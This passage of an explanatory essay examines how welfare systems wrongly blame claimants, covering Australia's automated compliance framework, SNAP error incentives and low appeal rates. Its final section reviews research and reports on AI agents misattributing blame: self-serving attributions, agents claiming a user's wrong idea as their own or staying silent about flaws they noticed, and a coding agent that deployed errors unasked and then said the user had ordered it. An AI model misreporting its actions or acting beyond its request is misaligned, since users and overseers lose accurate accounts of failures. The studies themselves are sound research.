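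| Comparisons of enrolment, such as Wu and Meyer's | None; they measure how many people lost benefits, not why |
| Surveys, such as the one in Arkansas | Some people who could not respond, by asking whether they knew the rule and what stopped them; lost replies only from memory |
| Records of returned post, unanswered calls and website failures | Many people who could not respond |
| Logs of incoming documents, compared with case files | People whose replies reached the agency and then disappeared |

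The new federal reporting rules don't fill the gap. According to slides published by the American Association on Health and Disability (AAHD, 2026), states must report enrolment, processing times, decision outcomes, and how many people are subject to the work requirement and comply with it. A state could report all of this accurately without knowing whether it had lost anyone's form, although CMS can ask for more.

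Health insurers could help identify people who were unable to answer. Nebraska pays private insurers to cover its Medicaid members and tells them whom it has dropped. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Nebraska Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* explains that these insurers know where those people live and which doctors or services they used. An insurer's records could show that a woman was in hospital when her reply was due, and the insurer could contact her within weeks, whereas public federal enrolment figures lag by six months. But insurers don't hold the state's intake logs, so they couldn't confirm that she had sent a form and the state had lost it.

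Nebraska could do that check itself by searching the phone records, returned post and unmatched documents for each member it dropped for not providing information. It had dropped only about 490 for that reason by the end of August, and Gonshorowski has said the state is small enough for a "hands-on process".

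## Why do quality checks, statistics and appeals miss these errors?

An agency that never compares its intake logs with its noncompliance codes may still hope to catch false codes through reviews, published statistics or appeals. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises unemployed people on benefits for missing compulsory tasks, had quality reviewers, quarterly statistics and a tribunal, but its errors still lasted for years. The reasons are unusually well documented because an ombudsman and a consulting firm later examined the framework.

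### Demerits, zones and automatic cancellations

The framework began in July 2018. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the rules and the main computer system, and Services Australia pays the benefits. DEWR also contracts outside organisations, called providers, which help people find work and monitor whether they meet their "mutual obligations", such as attending appointments and applying for jobs.

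A provider that decides a job seeker has missed an obligation without a valid reason can record a demerit. In the process described in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the first demerit moves him from the Green Zone to the Warning Zone. After the third, the provider interviews him to check whether he is capable of meeting his requirements. After the fifth, Services Australia makes its own assessment. He returns to the Green Zone if it finds him incapable and enters the Penalty Zone if it finds him capable.

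In the Penalty Zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs him a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, and he has to wait four weeks and make a new claim. To leave the zone, he must meet every requirement for three months.

Providers can also suspend payments until the recipient gets back in touch. In 2023–24 they issued 1,373,295 suspensions to 734,220 people, 6,895 of whom received a financial penalty, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

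### Different errors behind similar penalties

In April 2020, DEWR's IT staff found that the software had been keeping some people in the Penalty Zone too long ever since the framework began. A second fault, which followed policy changes in December 2020, had the same effect. Together the two faults affected an estimated 1,165 people. DEWR released the fixes in August and September 2023, soon after its assurance staff noticed that the faults were causing wrongful penalties. The fixes introduced another fault, which wrongly applied 99 penalties to 73 people.

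Suppose a woman meets every requirement for three months, but the software leaves her in the Penalty Zone. She then misses an appointment without a good excuse and loses a week's payment. The blame is partly misplaced because, although the record of the missed appointment is accurate, she lost money instead of receiving a demerit because of her false status as a persistent offender.

The unlawful cancellations had a different cause, a change in the law that the software did not reflect. Until April 2022, the law said that Services Australia "must" impose the penalty if someone in the Penalty Zone had no reasonable excuse. Parliament changed "must" to "may", so officers now also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, someone missed a morning appointment but came in later that day. But the software went on cancelling payments as soon as an officer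 recorded the third failure. By the time DEWR stopped this in July 2024, the software had made 985 such cancellations, affecting 964 people.

These cancellations were unlawful even when the person had missed the appointment without an excuse, because nobody had exercised the judgement that the law required. This serious failure by the agencies did not necessarily mean that the person was wrongly blamed, since the noncompliance code could be accurate.

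Providers' decisions were a third source of error. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had recorded against people in the Penalty Zone. After speaking to the job seekers, it rejected 27% of the recorded failures (about 4,900). The table groups its reasons for the rejections, which cover a slightly shorter period, and adds a judgement about what each reason shows about the cause.

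| Reason for rejecting the failure | Share | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Medical condition | 21% | Outside circumstances |
| Confused about the requirement, or complied at the wrong time or place | 21% | The user, unclear instructions, or both |
| Personal crisis, caring duties, bereavement or homelessness | 24% | Outside circumstances |
| Failure incorrectly reported, or unforeseeable transport difficulties | 8% | System fault or outside circumstances |
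| No failure, for example because the person attended on time or was not properly notified | 7% | Mostly system fault |
| Working, at a job interview or at another activity | 6% | Competing duties, possibly poor scheduling |
| Language, distance, drugs or alcohol, and other reasons | 13% | Varied |

The "no failure" group is the only clear case of misplaced blame, although it includes people who couldn't find the address. It makes up about 2% of all the failures investigated (7% of 27%). Another 2% fall under a code that covers both wrong reports by providers and late buses. So users were blamed for something that had not happened in perhaps 2% to 4% of these records, plus an unknown share of those where the instructions were confusing. This is probably an underestimate, because Services Australia rejected a provider's record only if the job seeker persuaded an officer.

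DEWR found a further fault, and a clearer case, in September 2024. Someone whose payment has been suspended must complete a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks of being told about it. The software instead counted from the notice of the original failure, which gave people two days less. A man who reconnected on day 27 would already have had his payment cancelled for not reconnecting within four weeks. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* acknowledges that such cancellations generally came too early from December 2020 until the end of 2025.

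Many people could be affected, since the Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, puts cancellations under these rules at more than 80,000 in a single year. But the accusation was false only for people who reconnected, or would have, in the last two days. Someone who never intended to reconnect lost the payment two days early, but the accusation would soon have been true.

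### Why the quality checks passed the cancellations

DEWR reviewed demerits, the histories of people close to the Penalty Zone, and the cases of people who had just entered it. It also tested before each release whether its software followed its business rules. But DEWR had not changed those rules in 2022, because it believed that the new law merely reflected existing practice. Software that cancelled payments automatically therefore followed the rules and passed the tests.

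Services Australia had a quality system that did check whether legislation supported a decision, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that it, too, was unlikely to have caught the error because the agency assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. A separate team investigated cases in which a customer had suffered serious harm, but it looked for poor administration, and these cancellations followed the official procedure. Services Australia also had to satisfy DEWR that it was applying penalties properly, which it did by supplying case studies when DEWR asked for them.

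Both agencies had missed an earlier chance to notice the problem. DEWR's policy staff thought its lawyers knew how the automatic cancellations worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. When Services Australia saw the draft bill in April 2021, it asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. DEWR assured the agency that existing processes would stay the same. The Ombudsman found no record of Services Australia raising the matter again.

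Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR received their draft advice in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations that July, ten months after the first warning. Its reviewers could have checked many more cases without finding the error, because comparing software with rules cannot reveal a mistake that both contain. Similarly, a caseworker cannot find an error by rereading an empty file.

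DEWR then hired the consulting firm Deloitte to compare the system with the law. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found more than 370 business rules, many of them not consistently linked to the legislation. Deloitte could not give assurance that the framework operated as the law intended. The system had no built-in check for people who had stayed in the Penalty Zone too long. To find out how the system had handled one person's case, staff had to work backwards from the software and its records. The lack of a usable trace also made automated decisions hard for a tribunal to examine.

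DEWR even had difficulty switching the software off. The department's head stopped the reconnection cancellations on 24 September 2024, but the system cancelled another 45 people's payments between October and December.

Deloitte's review left out Services Australia's systems and human decisions, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). It also contained false citations and misdescribed the court case that ended Robodebt. Rishniw, in *Targeted Compliance Framework*, wrote to the firm about the errors on DEWR's behalf. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) reproduces a news story in which the firm admitted using AI and an unnamed source said the firm's internal review attributed the problems to human error. Deloitte corrected the report in September 2025 and said the findings still stood. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance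 Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026. The main findings are still credible, since the Ombudsman reached similar ones separately and DEWR accepted that it had not properly translated the law into its system.

### "Newly disclosed information"

From July to September 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 job seekers who had providers. Most of these job seekers would have had five demerits. Services Australia found that 51% of the 3,820, about 1,950 people, were not capable of meeting the requirements in their job plans. In DEWR's data, "newly disclosed information" is the main reason in 60% of those cases, or roughly 1,170.

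"Newly disclosed" establishes only that Services Australia did not have the information before, though the phrase suggests that the job seeker had kept it back. A man in that group with a back injury may have told his provider about it months earlier, and the employment consultant may not have typed it in. Or the consultant may never have asked, the injury may have happened last week, or the man may have been embarrassed and said nothing.

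The Commonwealth Ombudsman gives good reason to doubt the provider's records in at least some cases. When his staff observed Services Australia's interviews, the background information from providers appeared "minimal and generic". The result of an interview depended most on whether the job seeker could speak up for himself and was willing to discuss his private life with a stranger. Job seekers often don't know what their provider has written down, so a man who has already told his provider about an injury has little reason to repeat it in the interview.

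Providers should also have noticed these difficulties at the interview after the third demerit. In early 2024, DEWR reviewed a set of these interviews and found that in 54% of them, the provider did not follow the correct procedure for updating a job seeker's requirements after finding that he could not meet them. A man could therefore have convinced his provider that his back problem kept him from meeting his requirements and still have received more demerits under the same job plan.

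Services Australia told the Ombudsman that a capability assessment does not "overturn" a provider's decision, and he changed his wording. It also thought that a balanced account would mention the opportunities job seekers have to speak to their provider before a cancellation. Both points are fair, because someone can become ill after a demerit that was justified at the time, and some people say nothing until they are about to lose money.

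But the code makes it impossible to count how many did. It also protects the provider's record, because a decision that changes on the basis of new information looks like one that was right when the provider made it. DEWR could tell these cases apart by adding two fields that record whether the provider had asked about the difficulty and whether the job seeker says he had mentioned it before. An auditor could then check his answer against emails, medical certificates and appointment notes.

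Software checks can miss the same errors. Before accepting a reported failure, Services Australia's system compares the date with other entries on the person's record, such as a medical exemption, and rejects the report if they conflict. This check is sensible, but it works only if someone has entered the exemption.

### Replies, compensation and the restart

DEWR accepted all the recommendations in the Ombudsman's first report, and Services Australia accepted the five that applied to it. Services Australia did not accept a recommendation in the second report to give people in the Penalty Zone five days to respond before suspending their payments, saying that this was for DEWR to decide.

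DEWR first checked its own records for the 964 people whose payments it had unlawfully cancelled, and found grounds to compensate 603 of them. It asked the other 361 for more information and recommended compensation for 37 of the 54 who replied. It then checked its computer records again and found another 11 people who should be paid. By December 2025 it had recommended A$936,125 for 651 people, an average of about A$1,440.

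DEWR was paying only people who would have kept their benefit if an officer had considered their circumstances as the law required. This is a defensible way to measure a loss, but it meant asking people to reconstruct events that were in some cases more than three years old. The Ombudsman called the approach unfair and unreasonable. DEWR's letter did not tell people when the cancellation had happened or why. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the service, and about a quarter of the group had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. It's not surprising that 307 people did not reply, and the lack of a reply is very weak evidence about whether they had lost money.

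A larger compensation scheme now covers the early reconnection cancellations. It also covers cancellations for refusing or losing a job, where officers may have cancelled benefits without exercising their discretion. DEWR began sending invitations in October 2026. A written statement will usually be enough to claim the lost benefit, but claims for more than A$250 in other losses need evidence. DEWR's *Principles of compensation* acknowledges that the department was at fault. These are improvements, but people still have to apply, and if they respond at the earlier group's rate of about 15%, most of those invited will get nothing. DEWR could avoid some of this by paying people automatically where its records already establish the loss.

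On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed cancelling payments when people don't reconnect within four weeks, the same kind of cancellation that the software had been making two days early. It also resumed suspending payments when people refuse work. Duggan, as head of the department, had promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that nothing would resume until he was satisfied that the decisions and IT systems would follow the law. The penalties for repeated failures are due to return in early 2027, with people involved in key parts of the decision.

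Welfare groups opposed the restart. The Antipoverty Centre and other members of DEWR's reference group said that the department had not answered their questions, and doubted that it could handle the extra phone calls. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that they feared people would be left without money for food or rent. The 2022 law had also required DEWR to adopt safeguards for digital services, but at the end of October 2026 the department was still considering comments on a draft.

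### A low error rate

Deloitte calculated that the framework's "detected error rate" was below 0.01%. It counted 1,326 people affected by three groups of faults over five years, and compared that number with the more than 640,000 cases the system handles in an average period. Turner (2025), in *Executive Sponsor weekly update on the TCF Assurance Review*, reports that the firm had already told officials in private that the faults had affected "statistically a very small number" of job seekers.

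The count includes only detected errors, and Deloitte itself found that the system had no reliable way to detect them. Many of the people it interviewed doubted that DEWR had found them all. The count leaves out the 964 unlawful cancellations and everyone whose payment stopped two days early. Power to Persuade's *Profit over people*, a critical article on a policy blog, says DEWR has identified 55 IT defects and that some of them probably involve wrong dates.

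The denominator also makes the rate look smaller. Most of the 640,000 people were never close to the Penalty Zone, so a fault there could not have harmed them. If 6,895 people received financial penalties each year, as in 2023–24, the five-year total would be about 34,500, and 1,326 would be nearly 4% of that. This comparison is rough because the number of penalties varies from year to year and some of the 1,326 may not have lost money. Still, a manager would worry much more about a fault affecting one penalised person in 25 than about one affecting fewer than one case in 10,000.

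DEWR's performance ratings for providers also hide errors. When DEWR has too little data to judge a provider on some measure, it rates the provider "moderate", which means meeting expectations. The Ombudsman recommended publishing "not assessed" instead, which is equivalent to recording "cause unknown" on a claimant's file. By contrast, a job seeker can receive a demerit when the system has no record of their attendance.

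### What American food stamp statistics reward

The United States measures errors in SNAP, its food aid programme, more thoroughly than most countries measure errors in any benefit. State reviewers examine two samples every year. One consists of households that received benefits and is used to calculate the payment error rate, which adds overpayments and underpayments. The national rate was 10.93% in the 2024 fiscal year, of which 9.26 percentage points were overpayments.

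The other sample consists of households that the state denied or cut off. It is used to calculate the case and procedural error rate, which is the share of those decisions that were wrong or broke the rules on procedure and notice. By an earlier version of this measure, Indiana's wrongful denials more than doubled during the IBM project. A person whose payslip the agency has lost receives no benefit, so she can appear only in this second sample, and her loss adds nothing to the payment error rate.

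Even a review of the second sample may miss the error in her case. When a household receives benefits, federal rules require the reviewer to investigate beyond the case file and interview the household. For a denial, the reviewer starts with the file and may telephone the household if the file doesn't settle the matter. A file that contains a request for a payslip, no payslip, and a denial dated after the deadline seems to settle it, so the reviewer may not call her. The second rate also includes correct denials with defective notices, so it doesn't measure the share of eligible people turned away.

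A state whose payment error rate stays well above the national average for two years can owe the federal government money, but there is no comparable penalty for wrongful denials. The federal government used to pay states bonuses for good performance, including for making few wrongful denials, but a 2018 law abolished these bonuses.

The 2025 budget law, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, greatly increased the stakes for payment errors. The federal government had always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the law as enacted, states will begin paying part of it in October 2027, and the payment error rate determines how much:

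| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

States with the highest rates can start paying later. A state that distributes $1 billion a year would owe nothing at a rate of 5.9% and $50 million at 6%. The law does not charge states based on their rate of wrongful denials. It also cut the federal share of administrative costs from half to a quarter, effective October 2026, so states pay more for any staff they assign to look for lost documents.

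A wrongful denial could save a state money, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 households each receive $200 a month. For 900 of them, whose incomes are steady, the state gets the payment wrong by an average of $10. For the other 100, whose hours change every week, the average error is $80. The state then loses documents from 50 of those 100 households and cuts them off, although all 50 are eligible.

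| | Before | After 50 wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits paid | $200,000 | $190,000 |
| Payment errors | $17,000 | $13,000 |
| Payment error rate | 8.5% | 6.8% |
| State's share of benefit costs | 10% | 5% |

The payment error rate has fallen and the state's share has halved because the households that were hardest to pay correctly no longer receive anything. This can happen without any official intending it. A manager who responds to a high error rate by asking everyone with irregular hours for more payslips has a legitimate reason, and may well reduce overpayments. But more requests mean more documents that can be lost, and the state pays for errors in only one of the two samples.

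States can also reduce payment errors in ways that help users, such as getting wages directly from payroll companies. The law rewards this just as much as reducing errors through procedural denials, and it is too early to know which response will be more common. A simple way to watch for a shift toward denials is to publish procedural denials and the case and procedural error rate beside the payment error rate. If payment errors fall while procedural denials rise, someone should check a sample of the denials against the intake logs.

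### Why appeals correct so few errors

People seldom appeal, even when they would probably win. In 2023, private Medicare plans, which insure older and disabled Americans, denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and the plans fully or partly reversed nearly 82% of the ones appealed. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were mistakes may be lower than 82%. Still, people who don't appeal haven't necessarily accepted the decision. When Michigan reviewed 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed, it reversed about 70% of them.

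In Australia, people cannot appeal some of the decisions that matter most. Services Australia does not review demerits, and sends people who dispute one back to the provider or to DEWR. Its finding that someone is capable of meeting their requirements, which puts them in the Penalty Zone, cannot be reviewed either. They can ask for a review of some other decisions, such as their job plan requirements or a suspension, and can then go to a tribunal. But by the time their payment is cancelled for repeated failures, they have usually been through five demerits and an assessment that they could not appeal.

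The agencies also did a poor job of telling people about their appeal rights. Services Australia's template cancellation letter told people that they had no reasonable excuse, but not why the officer had rejected the excuse they gave. The right to a review was in small print at the end. In one of the four recorded investigations that the Ombudsman's staff examined, the officer imposed a penalty without offering a review.

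DEWR could not tell the Ombudsman how many provider decisions job seekers had challenged, or how complaints about providers had ended. It did know that, together with Services Australia and the national helpline, it had received 11,652 complaints of all kinds in two years. Providers issued 1.37 million suspensions in just one of those years. DEWR started recording complaint outcomes in March 2025. Before that, it could not tell from its complaints data whether one provider's demerits were overturned more often than another's.

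Low appeal rates can make a bad system look accurate. Suppose an agency issues 4,000 noncompliance codes and 1,000 of them are false. One in ten of the people falsely blamed appeals, and 80 of those 100 win. The agency can report that it reversed 2% of its codes, even though 25% were false. If it records half the successful appeals as "new evidence received", it may count only the other 40 as errors and report 1%. An honest manager who saw that figure would probably conclude that the intake process was working.

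The agency also learns nothing from a successful appeal if it records the success as due to new evidence. Suppose a woman wins her appeal by producing a second copy of her payslip. The copy is new to the appeals officer, but it may be identical to the one she uploaded before the deadline. The officer restores her benefit and closes the case, and nobody asks the intake team to look for the first copy. A search might have found it in a holding folder, along with payslips from 300 other people.

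The Australian agencies had many individual corrections to learn from. Services Australia rejected 27% of Penalty Zone failures, and DEWR removed between 17% and 19% of the noncompliance events it examined in its own desk reviews. Services Australia can send a provider its reasons for rejecting a failure. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish how DEWR used the overturn rates, and found that DEWR had taken few steps against providers. Over two years, DEWR imposed one performance improvement plan, found seven contract breaches other than privacy breaches, and issued 11 warning notices. It also asked 29 providers to explain inappropriate use of the framework, but only from May 2024.

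An appeals officer can normally change one decision, but not the software or the provider's habits. Australia's government settled the first court challenge to Robodebt by cancelling one woman's debt, and went on averaging other people's incomes. An appeal helps other people only if someone identifies the cause of the error and searches for other cases that share it. DEWR could do that for the early reconnection cancellations by using its own records to list everyone whose payment stopped before the full four weeks had passed, whether or not they had complained.

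## Do AI agents blame users for their own mistakes?

When an AI agent fails at a task, it writes an account of what went wrong, and the user may read it before anyone at the company does. The account could be accurate, blame the user for the agent's mistake, or apologise for the user's mistake. Researchers have started to test which kind of account language models tend to give, but mostly on invented failures.

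### The same failure, judged twice

Actor-observer asymmetry is the tendency to blame circumstances for one's own failure but blame the person when someone else fails in the same way. A man who arrives late blames the traffic, while the colleague who waited for him thinks he is lazy. Li, Wu and colleagues looked for this pattern in language models in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026).

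The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failed tasks and told it to leave the cause open to argument. Half involve a person and an agent, and the other half involve an agent that plans and another that carries out the plan. In one example, an agent asks another to "clean up" a code file that contains unused parts. The second agent deletes twelve lines and reports that it has finished. It did what the request literally said, but the first agent probably also wanted the code to keep working. One could blame the vague request, or the second agent for not asking for clarification.

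Six models then judged every case twice from the same record. Each model was told once that it was the agent in the story and once that it was reviewing another agent's work. Both times, it had to choose between an internal cause (a fault of the agent's) and an external one, such as a vague instruction or a technical limit. The table shows the results for the 100 cases that involve a person.

| Model | Outside causes only when the model was the actor | Outside causes only when it was the reviewer | The agent both times | Outside causes both times |
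|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 94 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 79 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 74 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 72 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 51 | 16 |

A model can also change its answer because its output varies between runs, but that should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. GPT-5 changed its answer in the self-protecting direction in 22 cases and in the opposite direction in one, a split far too uneven to be chance. For GPT-5.1 the counts were five and one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a fifth of the time.

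Li and colleagues report that the asymmetry appears in more than 20% of cases for most models. This holds for cases between two agents, where all six models fell between 23% and 31%. In cases with a person, however, only GPT-5 and Qwen3-4B exceeded 20%. The smallest model did worst, but size doesn't fully explain the differences, since GPT-5-mini was more consistent than GPT-5.

When GPT-5.1 was the actor, it blamed outside causes in 55 of the 100 cases where the other party was an agent, but in only five where the other party was a person. The two sets of cases use different stories, so the comparison is rough. Still, a model that generally protected itself from blame would presumably do so with people too.

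### Why inconsistency is not false blame

None of these figures shows that a model falsely blamed anyone, because the cases have no true cause to compare the answers with. If GPT-5 blames the user when it is the actor and blames the agent when it is the reviewer, at least one of its answers is wrong or incomplete, but the test can't show whether the problem is in the actor's answer, the reviewer's, or both.

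The results do set an upper limit on false blame in these cases, because a model can have falsely blamed the user only where it chose an outside cause. As the actor, GPT-5 chose one in 27 of the 100 cases with a person (22 plus 5), Qwen3-4B in 45 and GPT-5.1 in five. The true number of false accusations could be as low as zero, and it is probably below these figures because some outside causes were technical limits and not the user's doing.

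Consistency doesn't prove accuracy either. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent both times in 94 cases, although Li and colleagues had designed the cases to be debatable. If the person had really been at fault in half of them, GPT-5.1 would have wrongly blamed the agent at least 45 times when judging as the actor. But the instructions for writing the cases specified a person who leaves out something that would seem obvious to a human. A reasonable judge might think a good assistant should nearly always have noticed the omission or asked about it, which would make 94 about right.

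An agent that takes too much blame is better for a claimant than one that accuses her. But if it apologises after every failure, she can't tell from the apology whether to resend her payslip or correct it. The apologies could also lead the agency's programmers to look for a fault that doesn't exist.

A model that seems to protect itself may also be responding to another difference between the two sets of instructions. In an experiment by Arslan, apparent self-protection disappeared once controls were added. Li and colleagues changed the model's whole role, from doing the work to reviewing. People expect reviewers to find faults, so some of the shift in its behavior may come from that expectation rather than a tendency to excuse itself.

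### Training a model to look at the evidence

To test a remedy, Li and colleagues needed failures with known causes. They used questions about company financial reports and questions that require a database query. In both, one program retrieves evidence and a model then works out the answer. If the evidence lacked something necessary, the cause was external, because even good reasoning could not have produced a reliable answer. If the evidence was sufficient but the answer was wrong, the cause was internal. The model also had to recognise cases that contained no error.

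GPT-5.1 wrote example analyses for training, each in three steps. First, the model gives a reaction typical of its role. An agent that did the work might complain about missing information, while a reviewer might call the answer careless. Next, the model checks that reaction against the evidence. Finally, it decides on a cause and whether to search again, revise the answer or confirm it. GPT-5.1 wrote two analyses of each case, one as a defensive agent and one as a critical reviewer, and both had to reach the same conclusion.

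The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on these examples and then let it practise. It wrote eight attempts at each case, and training made the attempts with higher scores more likely. The score was:

*R* = *R*<sub>1</sub> + 2*R*<sub>2</sub> + 4*R*<sub>3</sub>

*R*<sub>1</sub> rewards the three-step format, *R*<sub>2</sub> the correct cause, and *R*<sub>3</sub> the correct answer to the original question. Removing *R*<sub>2</sub> raised the share of financial cases in which the model blamed outside causes only when it was the actor from 5.4% to 16.8%. Rewarding correct answers was not enough to teach the model to explain its failures consistently.

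| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct cause, financial questions | Outside causes only as actor | Correct cause, database questions | Outside causes only as actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in both roles | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Told to use the three steps | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| Trained | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

The trained model identified the causes of failures more accurately than untrained models about eight times its size. It also answered more of the original questions correctly, probably because it could use the cause to decide what to do next. An agent that makes an arithmetic error but blames a missing table, for example, will keep searching for the table instead of correcting the arithmetic.

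Despite the improvement, the trained model still misidentified the cause in 29% of the financial cases and 39% of the database cases. About 65% of the database cases contained no error, so if the 39% figure covers all the database cases, a program that always answered "no error" would beat the trained model. On the financial questions, no fixed answer would be right more than 42% of the time.

Li and colleagues also gave the 200 ambiguous cases to the model they had trained on financial questions. In cases between two agents, the self-protecting pattern fell from 29 to 11. In cases with a person, the trained model blamed the agent less often than any other model they compared. They describe this as assigning responsibility by the evidence instead of favouring the user. That may be right, but those cases have no known cause, so the result shows only that the model became more likely to blame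 something else. Its training had covered incomplete evidence from a search program but not unclear requests from people. Before using such a model to explain failures to claimants, an agency would want to know whether it had become fairer or only less likely to blame the agent.

### Sharing a loss with a partner

Another test for self-protection is to compare how much credit an agent claims for a success with how much blame it accepts for a failure. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg et al., 2026) applied this test to 800 agents, all based on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, and compared them with 764 people who had played the same game.

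In the game, two partners look for food along a line of nine positions. Positions further along offer more food and a greater risk that a predator will catch the pair. Each partner picks a position, and the pair goes to the midpoint and shares the gain or loss equally. Each partner then rates its own share of the credit or blame from 0 to 1.

People's share of the credit was on average 0.081 higher than their share of the blame. For agents the gap was 0.031, so they were somewhat self-serving, but less so than people.

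The game has an advantage over the ambiguous cases because it records what each partner chose. If one picked position 8 and the other position 2, the first contributed more to the risk of capture. People gave this difference more weight after a capture than after a success. Agents did the opposite, and after a capture their blame depended only about half as much as people's on who had been bolder (a slope of 0.036, compared with 0.066). An agent can therefore be less self-serving than a person on average and still divide the blame less accurately in a particular case.

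The study used a single model, which the researchers instructed to be cautious, neutral or bold. It paired agents only with other agents, so we don't know whether an agent would divide blame the same way with a customer. Okada and colleagues also found that agents' statements about responsibility had little connection with how far the agents adjusted to their partners, and warn against relying on such statements to oversee agents.

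### Taking the user's mistake as one's own

Sometimes an agent misjudges the source of a mistake in the user's favour. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks from six existing tests and added a confident but wrong suggestion from the user. They tested five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, which are newer than the models that judged the ambiguous cases. The wrong suggestions made the agents considerably less successful. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, completed 67.4% of a set of command-line tasks without them and 36.0% with them.

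The Google DeepMind researchers also looked at how agents fixing software bugs described the bad advice. In one case, the user said the cause was a login form that failed to clean up what people typed. Gemini 3.5 Flash later wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem", as though the idea had been its own.

An agent might also have thought of the same wrong idea on its own, so the researchers ran the same tasks without the suggestion. They used a language model to pick out statements about whose idea something was, and then check whether each one referred to the user's suggestion. In both models they examined, the agent claimed the wrong idea as its own more than twice as often when the user had suggested it.

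This protects the user from blame, but it makes the trace less reliable. An auditor who read only the agent's reasoning would conclude that the agent came up with the bad idea and would look for the fault in the wrong place. The user might also keep making the same suggestion, since nobody has told her it was wrong.

Agents didn't always tell users about a problem they had noticed. In simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, three Gemini models recognised the flaw in the customer's idea in about 92% of conversations, judging by their written reasoning. In 23% to 34% of those conversations, depending on the model, they never mentioned it to the customer. General instructions to watch for misleading suggestions reduced the damage but did not remove it.

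One simulated customer wanted to change some T-shirts in an order to purple, then said that cancelling the order would solve the problem. When the agent asked him to confirm, he told it to record that he no longer needed the order. The agent cancelled the $2,772.44 order without asking whether that would get him the purple shirts. The shop's record would contain the customer's false reason and his consent, so anyone who reviewed only that record would probably think the agent had done its job. Both were partly at fault, because the customer gave bad instructions and the agent had the information to question them.

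### Different explanations for different people

If an agent writes notes about claimants, its explanations could also depend on who they are. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, tested three models on about 140,000 prompts describing people who succeed or fail at something, such as passing a programming class. The prompts varied the person's gender, race, religion and nationality, partly through names. The model chose among four explanations, and the researchers used its probabilities to calculate:

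*d* = (*p*<sub>effort</sub> + *p*<sub>ability</sub>) − (*p*<sub>difficulty</sub> + *p*<sub>luck</sub>)

Suppose a model attributes one student's failure to low effort with probability 0.5, low ability with 0.2, a hard test with 0.2 and bad luck with 0.1. Then *d* is 0.4, and the model attributes the failure mostly to the student. If substituting another student's name changes the probabilities to 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, *d* is −0.2, and the model attributes the same failure mostly to circumstances.

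The researchers conclude that models give marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their detailed results are more mixed. When the prompt described only one person, the models often attributed failures by Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people to the individual. When the prompt added a second person with the same result, all three models became more inclined to blame failure on the individual. A model's explanation could also change when the prompt included someone else's opinion of the cause. That is a concern for welfare agencies, where an AI agent may read a caseworker's note before writing its own.

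Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts don't establish why anyone failed. Two students with the same result might have failed for different reasons, and the study can't determine which explanation is correct. It can show that changing only the name changes the explanation, which is a good reason to run the same check on any agent that writes about claimants. The three models are also fairly old, and newer ones may behave differently.

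None of these four studies measures how often agents misplace blame, and none involves an agent that serves benefit claimants. The simulated customer service study comes closest, but it measured whether agents followed bad advice, not whom they blamed afterwards.

### When an agent mistakes its own words for the user's

Coding agents have blamed some users for the agents' own mistakes. Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to preview an article and list its five worst errors. Claude Code listed five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the article with the errors. When Dwyer asked whether it had done that, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

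The harm was small, since Claude Code corrected the article and republished it. But here the true cause is fairly clear, at least from Dwyer's account and screenshots. The agent took an action nobody had requested and told the user he had requested it. On another occasion it asked him whether to continue a search for flights, answered its own question with thanks, and added that he would check the remaining routes himself.

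A few months later, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collected similar reports from other people. In one, Claude told itself to shut down an additional server and then said the user had given the order. In another, it asked whether it should save its progress and treated its own question as the user's approval.

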